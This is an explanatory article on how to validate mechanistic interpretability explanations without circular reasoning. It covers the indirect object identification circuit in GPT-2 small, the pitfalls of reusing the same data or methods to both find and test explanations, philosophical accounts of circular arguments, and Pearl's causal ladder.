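# How to validate explanations of neural network internals without circular reasoning

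## What does it mean to explain a neural network's internals?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers measure and alter what happens inside a network, then propose an explanation, such as that some parts detect which name in a sentence is repeated and others copy the other name to the output. A correct explanation could help people predict what a network will do on untested inputs or find out why it went wrong. But nobody wrote the mechanism down in advance, so researchers usually have no known answer to check an explanation against, and they often test it with the same tools and data that suggested it. Whether such a test can show anything depends on exactly what the explanation claims.

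### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation that starts with numbers representing an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. The network multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. One round of this is a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs are close to the desired ones, and the weights then stay fixed. An activation is the number that a unit inside the network takes while the network processes an input, so activations change from one input to the next.

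Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of activations, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes how well that position and the earlier ones match a query, and copies information from them in proportion to the match. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, then transform the information at each position separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit makes a token more probable. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

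Anyone with a neural network's file can read every weight, record every activation and repeat any run exactly. Yet in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that nobody could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at the weights. They argued that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it unbeatably. No one has a comparably short recipe for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that networks which do complicated things have no short description either, because training fills the weights with so much irregular detail about the world. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are betting that at least some of these networks' behaviours do have one.

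The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the implementation of that algorithm in hardware. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that people already know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation but lack the algorithm.

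### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Explaining a neural network's internals requires identifying parts to describe. Single neurons are often poor choices because many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that stand for some property of the input. One example is a direction along which activations shift whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues object that people use "feature" for both the thing inside the model and the property in the world. They recommend the philosophers' terms, "vehicle" for the first and "content" for the second. Finding a vehicle does not by itself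 establish its content.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that performs a particular task. In a well-known example, a pair of attention heads continues repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the pair raises the score of "B".

Researchers in the field commonly use four tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations, such as whether the current word is a noun. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting a head's output to zero or to its average, to test whether the model can still do the task. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. If copying a head's output from a sentence about Paris into a run on a sentence about Rome makes the model answer "France", the head matters to that answer. A sparse autoencoder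 (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each a direction in activation space. Researchers train it to reconstruct the activations accurately while using few features at once. The features come without labels, so a person or another model has to work out what each one stands for.

### Two ways to search

A complete explanation has to specify an algorithm and where in the network it runs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises rectangles. The algorithm might be to detect edges, detect right angles, then check that there are four right angles. The location is the set of neurons that perform each step.

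Méloux and colleagues describe two search strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then interpret its parts. They often score the circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. In "what-then-where", researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that behave like its variables. To test a match, they change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and count how often the two outputs still agree. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws a closely related contrast between finding roles for given components and finding components for given roles.

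A where-then-what search can end with a circuit that works well but that nobody can interpret. A what-then-where search can only find algorithms that someone has proposed, and according to Méloux and colleagues, there is no systematic method for choosing the candidates.

### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known product of a where-then-what search. It studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model assigned a higher logit to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 in favor of the right name.

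A simple algorithm would solve the task by listing the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining name. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads in seven groups implement this algorithm.

| Group of heads | Claimed role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
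| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one, which gives another signal that the name is a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", collect these signals and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
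| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying when researchers knock out the name movers |

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. They mainly used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes and leaves its other effects unchanged. For each head, they swapped in the activation from a matching sentence with three unrelated names and measured how far the logit difference fell. Patching the direct route to the output produced a large drop for three heads in the later layers. They called these heads name movers. They then looked for earlier heads that steer the name movers' attention, found four, and repeated the process one step further back.

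Wang and colleagues report gaps in their account. They did not have time to run some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads. They also did not intervene on the MLPs in the main experiments, although removing all the MLPs after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

The circuit remains a standard reference. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, include it among six published analyses against which they grade explanations written by AI agents. But its size depends on the question being asked. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the last token. A set qualified if replacing its heads' outputs with those from a prompt with a different right answer made the model switch to that answer more than 90% of the time.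 Three heads were enough in GPT-2 small, and two were enough in five other models with the same architecture whose training differed only in its random seed. All six models are at least 98.9% accurate, so the difference does not show up in accuracy. The three-head result is compatible with the 26-head circuit because the larger circuit also includes the heads that work out which name is repeated.

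### Readable, influential, or playing a role

Three claims about a component are easy to confuse: that one can read a property from its activations, that the component affects the output, and that it plays a particular stated role.

A probe can show that information is readable from a network's activations, but this can imply little about whether the network uses it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket always depends on the most recent bracket still open. A probe could read the nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, yet removing the directions it relied on did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy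 on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a randomly chosen link. Further interventions indicated that the depth directions do help steer attention, so it is safe to conclude only that the model can do without them, not that it never uses them.

Something similar happens with concepts that matter for safety. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a probe for true and false statements into SAE features. The features that best matched the probe's direction were poor predictors of the model's behaviour. Ablating features selected for how they activate as well as for this match flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as ablating the best-matching features.

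Knowing that a component influences the output is still not enough to know its role. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early games console, and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three video games they tested from running. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors carry out elementary operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need and another does not, so it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

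Showing that a component has a particular role therefore takes more evidence than the effect of removing it. Wang and colleagues tested directly whether the name movers copy names. They fed the representation of a name through a head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name, and looked at which tokens this favoured. For all three heads, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A small removal effect also does not prove that a component has no role. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

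### Finding an explanation and justifying it

How someone found an explanation is a separate question from whether there is good reason to believe it. Even a hunch can turn out to be right. A careful search can still produce flukes, because a procedure that tries many circuits and keeps the best will tend to keep some that did well only by chance on the prompts it used.

He and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong in ten training runs of another small language model. They collected 855 claims that a task needs one head fewer than it does, each false for every set of heads that the search had proposed. Of these claims, 151 looked true when judged by the search's own scores on 256 pairs of prompts. Estimates from 100 freshly drawn prompts also accepted 12% of the false claims, so small samples can mislead even when the search data is not reused. A stricter test, which keeps drawing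 new prompts until the evidence is strong enough, accepted false claims in 0.1% of 171,000 trials.

One way to justify an explanation is to test a prediction that wasn't used to find it. If GPT-2 small picks the right name by spotting the repeated one, then repeating both names should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, the correct answer, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John, whose name was already repeated, had no such effect. This is decent evidence that the model relies on repetition, but weaker evidence for the 26-head circuit, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

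The researchers justify their circuit mainly with three numerical criteria, which much later work has adopted or modified. Critics have charged that these tests rely on the same kind of intervention that was used to find the circuit. To run the circuit C without the rest of the full model M, the researchers replace the output of every head outside C with its average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but erases the information about which name is repeated. F(C) is then the average logit difference between the right and wrong names.

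Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, with a smaller |F(M) − F(C)| indicating a closer match. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's F(M) of 3.56, which is why people often describe the circuit as 87% faithful. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete account.

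Suppose a model M has two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the task. A circuit C that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. The completeness criterion is meant to catch this by requiring C and M to behave alike when the same components are removed from both. Formally, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of components in C, where F measures performance on the task and ∖ means "without". In this example, removing the known sub-circuit leaves C with nothing, while M still does the task using the other sub-circuit, so the difference reveals the omission.

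26 heads form too many possible sets K to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gaps were small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst K, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit fails this version of the test.

Minimality tests whether the circuit C includes unnecessary components. For each component v in C, there should be some set K of other components in the circuit such that removing v along with K gives a clearly different F from removing K alone, meaning that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every head passed, but for some heads the difference was as little as 1% of the original logit difference, and the researchers could choose a favourable K for each head.

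All three formulas compare outputs. None contains a term for what a head does, so swapping the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition" would not change any score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of agreement between outputs behavioural faithfulness. They contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations at each layer.

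## When is a test of an explanation circular?

A test supports an explanation only if a false explanation would have had a fair chance of failing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites Thomas Reid's remark that it would be ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, because he would say yes either way. A test of an explanation is circular in the same way when it shares something with the search that produced the explanation, and this makes a pass likely whether or not the explanation is true. The shared element may be the data, the method, the objective, an assumed mapping between the explanation and the network, or the judge, as when one language model both writes and grades explanations.

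### Selecting and testing on the same data

Suppose a researcher measures how strongly each of 1,000 components affects a behaviour, and none of them has any effect. The scores, expressed in standard errors, are then independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest score averages about 3.2. The chance that all 1,000 stay below 3 is 0.99865 to the power 1,000, or about 26%, so about three in four such searches produce a false discovery more than three standard errors above zero. A single component chosen in advance would score that high by luck only about once in 740 tries. Measuring the top-scoring component again on the same data returns the same score, whereas its expected score on fresh data is zero.

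Statisticians call this kind of circularity double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it to the 1940s and reports that it is still common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe how it produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour in brain imaging.

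A larger dataset does not solve the problem. More prompts shrink the standard error, but the winner still averages 3.2 standard errors. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured a similar effect in ordinary machine learning, where people pick the best of several model configurations by their scores on the test data. The inflation was as pronounced in datasets of more than 5,000 rows as in those of under 500. It became systematic with five or more configurations. There was none with one or two, so someone who tried only that many could easily conclude that the practice is safe.

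Interpretability researchers double dip when they rank heads or features by their effects and then report the effects of the top few on the same prompts. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic for a component chosen this way. The simplest repair, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability δ by the number of candidates. For a score between 0 and 1, one standard formula requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) trials to estimate the average to within ε. With δ and ε both at 0.05, a component chosen in advance needs 738 trials. Correcting for 1,000 candidates raises the number to 2,120 per component, less than three times as many.

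The oldest remedy is to select on one part of the data and test on another. This reduces statistical power, as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out, because each step has less data. The loss matters little when researchers generate prompts from templates and can always make more. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), for example, selected a group of attention heads that seemed to copy tokens, then intervened on them using held-out prompts. It did the same to 200 control groups of heads from the same layers with similar observable properties. The selected heads had an effect of 1.092, while the control groups ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. Neither luck nor the matched properties can plausibly explain that gap.

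Testing a circuit on held-out prompts is not enough if they come from the same templates used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples that represent a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. A circuit may therefore do well on thousands of new sentences and still include particular components because of how someone worded the templates.

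### Sharing a method, an objective or a mapping

Testing on fresh data guards against a chance fit to the original data, but it does not remove an error built into the method. Patching and ablation, for example, both send the remaining components signals they would not normally receive. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and show that a faithfulness score can rank one circuit above another of equal size even when the lower-ranked circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better. If a search by patching picks a circuit that happens to suit the distorted context, that circuit will tend to pass a faithfulness test that creates a similar context, even on fresh data.

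A test can also be circular because it scores an explanation on the objective used to produce it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to reconstruct activations, so good reconstruction, even on new text, mostly shows that the training worked. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Circuit searches face a similar problem. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to look for circuits, acknowledges that a circuit can reach high faithfulness and still be an artefact of the agents' reward.

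Other tests depend on a mapping between the explanation and the network. To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers need a rule ω that translates a change I to one of the algorithm's variables into a change ω(I) to the network's activations. Asiaee defines fidelity as

F = 1 − E[d(network's output after ω(I), algorithm's output after I)],

where d measures disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, and E is the average over inputs and changes. The method that proposes the algorithm also supplies ω. A high F therefore shows that the algorithm and the mapping fit together, but perhaps only because someone searched through many mappings until one fitted. *The Dead Salmons* cites a proof that existing methods of this kind can produce explanations even for random networks.

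Better statistics won't show whether the mapping is right. Asiaee certified, with 95% confidence, that each of five circuits for indirect object identification restores at least 95% of GPT-2 small's normal behaviour when researchers copy the circuit's normal activations into a run on a corrupted prompt. The circuits have between 3 and 13 heads. All five certificates can be correct without showing which circuit is the mechanism. Asiaee calls this the difference between estimating a quantity and identifying a causal structure.

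The object under test can even determine where researchers measure it. To find out whether an SAE feature matters, they usually remove it at the token where it is most active and record how the model's predictions change. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) points out that the SAE determines which token that is. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting point, with one training choice different in each. For a given feature, two of them had the same most-active token only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% expected from choosing at random among the tokens where the feature was active. When each SAE was tested at its own most-active tokens, differences between SAEs in a feature's measured effect accounted for 7.6% of the variance in one language model and 11.9% in another. Measuring every SAE at the same tokens reduced these figures to about zero and 2.4%. An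 earlier draft had concluded that causal importance is not a property of the feature, but Noël withdrew that conclusion after controlling for position.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often treat a good score as if it identified a cause. They audited ten interpretability papers. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two, and another three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the audit shows that the habit exists in prominent work but doesn't measure how common it is.

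### The tests of the indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit in the field was found and tested with related methods. Wang and colleagues found its heads by path patching, then used knockouts to score its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Both procedures take replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, and both measure success by the logit difference on sentences from the same 15 templates. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a page on an unsigned website that grades interpretability claims, therefore describes the result as confirmation by the same family of methods. It also cites later work in which the circuit's faithfulness fell from 87% to below 50% under other kinds of ablation.

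Luck is less of a concern here, because the templates supply plenty of sentences and the main effects are large. The three scores also don't depend on a questionable mapping, because they don't use labels such as "name mover". For the same reason, they can't support those labels. Evidence for the labels has to come from methods outside the patching family, and Wang and colleagues provide a fair amount of it.

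| Group of heads | Evidence that does not rely on patching |
|---|---|
| Name movers | The weights copy names, and a head that attends more to a name also pushes the output further towards it (correlation above 0.81) |
| Negative name movers | With the sign of their output reversed, they copy names 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head |
| Duplicate token heads | In strings of random tokens, they attend strongly to an earlier occurrence of the current token |
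| Induction heads | In repeated random sequences, they find the token that followed last time and raise its score |
| S-inhibition heads | They attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51 |

The copying results are the most persuasive of these. Wang and colleagues used patching to decide which heads to examine, but a head that seemed important only because patching had disturbed the network would probably have scored like an average head on copying names.

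The evidence is weaker for the heads in the middle of the circuit. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", which fits the claim that they reduce the name movers' attention to that name, but only patching shows that effect. Wang and colleagues also say they do not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The random sequences show that the induction heads can continue a pattern, but their supposed role in this circuit is to signal where the repeated name first appeared, and the researchers did not investigate how they do that. The experiment in which repeating both names confused the model is also independent of patching, but it supports the algorithm more than it supports any assignment of heads to its steps.

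Researchers can also change what counts as success. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits, including this one, reproduce the full model's mistakes. GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes on the standard sentences that an average logit difference barely reflects them. If a circuit gives the right answer where the model gives the wrong one, it is missing something that determined the model's choice. Researchers still have to disable the rest of the network to run the circuit alone, so only the test's criterion is independent.

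### Circular arguments

Philosophers distinguish several kinds of circular argument. The simplest is premise circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. The argument "p, therefore p" is valid but doesn't establish p. An interpretability researcher would make this error by defining a name mover as any head that patching picks out, then citing the patching as proof that the head is a name mover. Mechanistic Validity notes that if "the circuit" means whatever activation patching returns, a method that finds different heads doesn't contradict that result, because "the circuit" means something different for each method.

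An argument is rule-circular when it uses the rule of inference it is supposed to justify, even though its conclusion is not one of its premises. For example, "Induction has worked so far, so it will go on working" uses induction to justify induction. Critics make the same objection to philosophers who defend inference to the best explanation by arguing that its reliability best explains the success of science.

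Epistemic circularity concerns where an argument's premises come from. Alston (1986) introduced the idea in *Epistemic Circularity*, where he imagines someone trying to show that sense perception is reliable. They collect a large sample of perceptual beliefs, such as that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, check each one, and find that 97% are true. None of the premises states that perception is reliable, but the person has to use perception to check the beliefs. Taking a photograph doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to look at the photograph.

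Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose people are justified in believing what they seem to see unless they have a strong reason for doubt, and need not first show that perception is reliable. Then the checker is justified in each premise, and the premises support the conclusion. Alston denied that the checker must also be justified in trusting perception, because whatever justified that trust would need its own justification, leading to a regress. But the argument cannot rationally persuade somebody who truly doubts perception, because that person will not accept the premises. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, a later reply, argues that accepting such arguments has more serious drawbacks than Alston thought.

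But disreputable methods can use the same defence. Alston conceded in later work that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its practitioners can use its track record to show that it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, in which Roxanne has no idea whether her fuel gauge works. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then notes that the gauge was right. After many such observations she infers that the gauge is reliable, but she would have inferred the same thing if it were stuck on "full".

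Roxanne's procedure is worthless because it could not have turned out any other way. Other checks within a single source can often reveal an error. For example, someone who thinks they see a goldfinch outside may walk up to the window and discover that it is a yellow leaf, correcting one perception with another.

### The experimenter's regress

Scientists face a practical version of this problem when nobody knows the right answer in advance. The sociologist Harry Collins named it the experimenter's regress. As Franklin (1999) summarises it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a correct outcome is one obtained with a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome.

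Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 Joseph Weber claimed to have detected about seven signals a day with a large aluminium bar. Six other experiments found nothing. Feiten recounts in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Weber criticised all six, and that Weber's critics also found fault with five. The physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect before they could know which detectors worked. Collins interviewed them and found that they also judged experiments by things like the experimenter's reputation, personality and university. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten objects that this doesn't follow, since people can use bad criteria even when good ones exist.

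The obvious way to avoid this circularity is calibration, which means testing the instrument on something already understood. Some of Weber's critics sent electrostatic pulses into their detectors and eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. Their detectors turned out to be at least as sensitive as his. Collins replied that this assumes a pulse affects the bar in the same way as a gravitational wave, and one physicist objected that a pulse strikes one end of the bar while a wave acts on all of it. Franklin regards calibration as a reasonable way to validate results independently of their interpretation, according to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017). Calibration does rest on an assumption, as Collins says, but people can test it. The physicist who objected to the pulses, for example, tried to calibrate a detector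 with a small rotating bar, which would exert a gravitational pull on it.

Interpretability has its own version of the regress. Researchers judge a circuit-finding method by whether it finds the right circuits, but their best guide to which circuits are right is what good methods have found. *MechRL* partly relies on published circuits as its ground truth, reasoning that people found them without using its reward. This rules out one shared source of error. But if those people used patching, as Wang and colleagues did, the published circuits may contain patching's mistakes, and a new method would score well by repeating them. Researchers can calibrate methods here too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes networks that researchers compile from a simple program, so they know the mechanism in advance. As with Weber's bar, they must still establish whether the surrogate resembles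 what it stands in for, in this case a trained network.

### How much is a passed test worth?

Sharing a method with the search does not make a test worthless. How much the overlap matters depends on how much likelier it makes a false explanation to pass. Let H be the claim that the explanation is true. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | pass) / P(not H | pass) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(pass | H) / P(pass | not H)].

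The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Evidence supports an explanation to the degree that the evidence is more likely if the explanation is true than if it is false. Suppose a researcher initially gives an explanation a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and can choose between two tests.

| Test | Chance of a pass if true | Chance of a pass if false | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
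|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Demanding | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

Passing the lenient test multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by 1.06, while passing the demanding test multiplies them by 9.5. True explanations pass both tests equally often, so we can't tell whether a test is lenient or demanding from the fact that true explanations reliably pass it.

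Repeating the lenient test helps little. Even if ten passes were independent, they would raise the probability only to 0.30. If the false explanation passes because of a flaw in the method, the passes aren't independent, and later ones add almost no evidence. Failing the lenient test, however, cuts the probability nearly in half, so a test that is too easy can still provide evidence against an explanation. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads this way. Interventions had suggested their original account, and another intervention, knocking out the name movers, showed that it was incomplete.

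The chance that a false explanation passes also depends on how it is false. Patching on fresh prompts can be a demanding test if the rival explanation is luck, but it may be very lenient if the rival is that patching itself distorts the network. About 18% of the false claims about how few heads a task needs passed under He and colleagues' search scores, but that rate doesn't show how often a wrong account of what the heads do would pass a patching test.

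A control can show that a test is too lenient. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied a group of heads that a language model needs for adding and subtracting times. Restoring the leading head's normal activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, which might suggest that the head carries the instruction to add or subtract. Quirke then moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the answer to the addition problem rose by 1.209, as it would if the head carried an instruction to add, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt. The first increase would have appeared with or without such an instruction, so it was not evidence for one.

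The philosopher Deborah Mayo builds a theory of evidence around this kind of question. In her theory, a claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the result and the test would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. Unlike the Bayesian calculation, this requires no prior probability, which is convenient in interpretability, where a starting figure such as 0.2 is largely guesswork. Karl Popper had earlier distinguished confirmation, the accumulation of favourable results, from corroboration, which a theory earns by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Mechanistic Validity turns Popper's idea into a practical rule that researchers should state the metric, the threshold and the dataset before they collect the evidence. Otherwise they can explain away a low faithfulness score by saying that the circuit is "distributed".

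By Mayo's standard, two tests from the same family can differ greatly in severity. The smaller version of Wang and colleagues' circuit, which lacked the backup and negative heads, scored better on faithfulness than the 26-head version. But when random sets of heads were knocked out, the full model performed much better than the smaller circuit and about as well as the 26-head circuit. This was a severe test of whether the backup and negative heads belonged in the account, even though it used the same knockout method as the faithfulness score. It was not severe enough to show that the larger circuit was complete. When Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, both circuits departed from the model by similarly large amounts.

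## What do interventions on a network establish?

Changing a component and measuring the effect on the output usually gives better evidence than only observing the component. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, altering one activation in the second run, and compare the outputs. Nothing else differs between the runs, so the alteration must have caused any difference in the outputs. The result also doesn't depend on how the researcher describes the component.

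*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an experiment by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and its probability for "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

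These neurons almost certainly matter to this answer, but calling them the mechanism behind it is a much bigger claim. It depends on assumptions that the demonstration doesn't test, for example that removing the neurons took away something specific to the riddle rather than something the model needs for any question, and that removing other neurons could not have had the same effect.

### Pearl's three rungs

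The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder of three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to interpretability. Its main example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
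|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is readable from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether it works against new jailbreaks |
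| Counterfactual | On this particular prompt, which the model wrongly answered, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

To measure association, researchers compare p(y | h) with p(y), where h is the activations and y is the model's response. To measure the effect of an intervention, they compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" means that they set the activations to h̃ instead of waiting for them to take that value. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, if an earlier layer detects violent words, and this affects both h and whether the model refuses, then h will predict refusal even if h itself has no effect on refusal.

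Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual (third-rung) claims in interpretability are really interventional (second-rung), because a counterfactual requires a model of what would have stayed fixed. This requirement is easier to meet for neural networks than for patients, because anyone can rerun the jailbroken prompt with one activation changed and see whether the model refuses. But rerunning it with the model "recognising that the request is harmful" requires knowing which activations amount to that recognition. Counterfactual claims about concepts, which are the ones people usually care about, are therefore much harder to establish than those about activations.

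A common mistake in interpreting interventions is to confuse sufficiency with necessity. If patching a set of components S changes the behaviour, the patch is sufficient to shift the output, but the model may still be able to do the task without S, and patching another set may work just as well. Joshi and colleagues endorse testing in both directions, by restoring S's normal activations in a corrupted run and corrupting S in a normal one.

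They also ran a pilot audit of 186 claims in 50 papers to find out how often a claim's wording goes beyond its method. They put probes on the first rung and patching on the second, and counted words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as third-rung claims. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% used wording above their method's rung (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). For 12.4% the gap was two rungs, as when a paper uses a probe and reports what the model "encodes".

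A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Seven language models separately coded all the claims and agreed moderately well on the size of the gap, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they were probably trained on many of the same papers, so they may share mistakes. The coding also ignored hedges such as "may encode" and treated "the circuit" as a claim that only one exists, though an author may mean just the circuit they found. Reclassifying the 12 claims whose gap depends only on conventions like these lowers the rate to 47%. The rate measures how easily someone could read too much into a claim, and Joshi and colleagues ask people not to cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

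### The assumptions behind a causal claim

A causal conclusion follows from an experiment only under certain conditions. Economists call these conditions identification assumptions and routinely state them. Lin and Liu list the assumptions that common interpretability methods depend on.

| Method | What has to be true for the usual causal claim to follow |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components account for every causal route to the behaviour; patching opens no route that is normally dormant; the metric captures the behaviour of interest |
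| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary recovers the model's own features; those features do not split into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; together they include everything that matters causally |
| Matching an algorithm to activations | The match survives interventions; the search found a real correspondence and not a statistical artefact |
| Probing followed by ablation | The information sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that information |

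There is already evidence against some of these assumptions. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a large SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an SAE recovers a single correct dictionary.

None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's first audit has a section stating its identification assumptions, although six discuss some of them. Two people then coded 30 papers for Lin and Liu, who report that none of those has such a section either. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue and year, which can't show what sections a paper contains.

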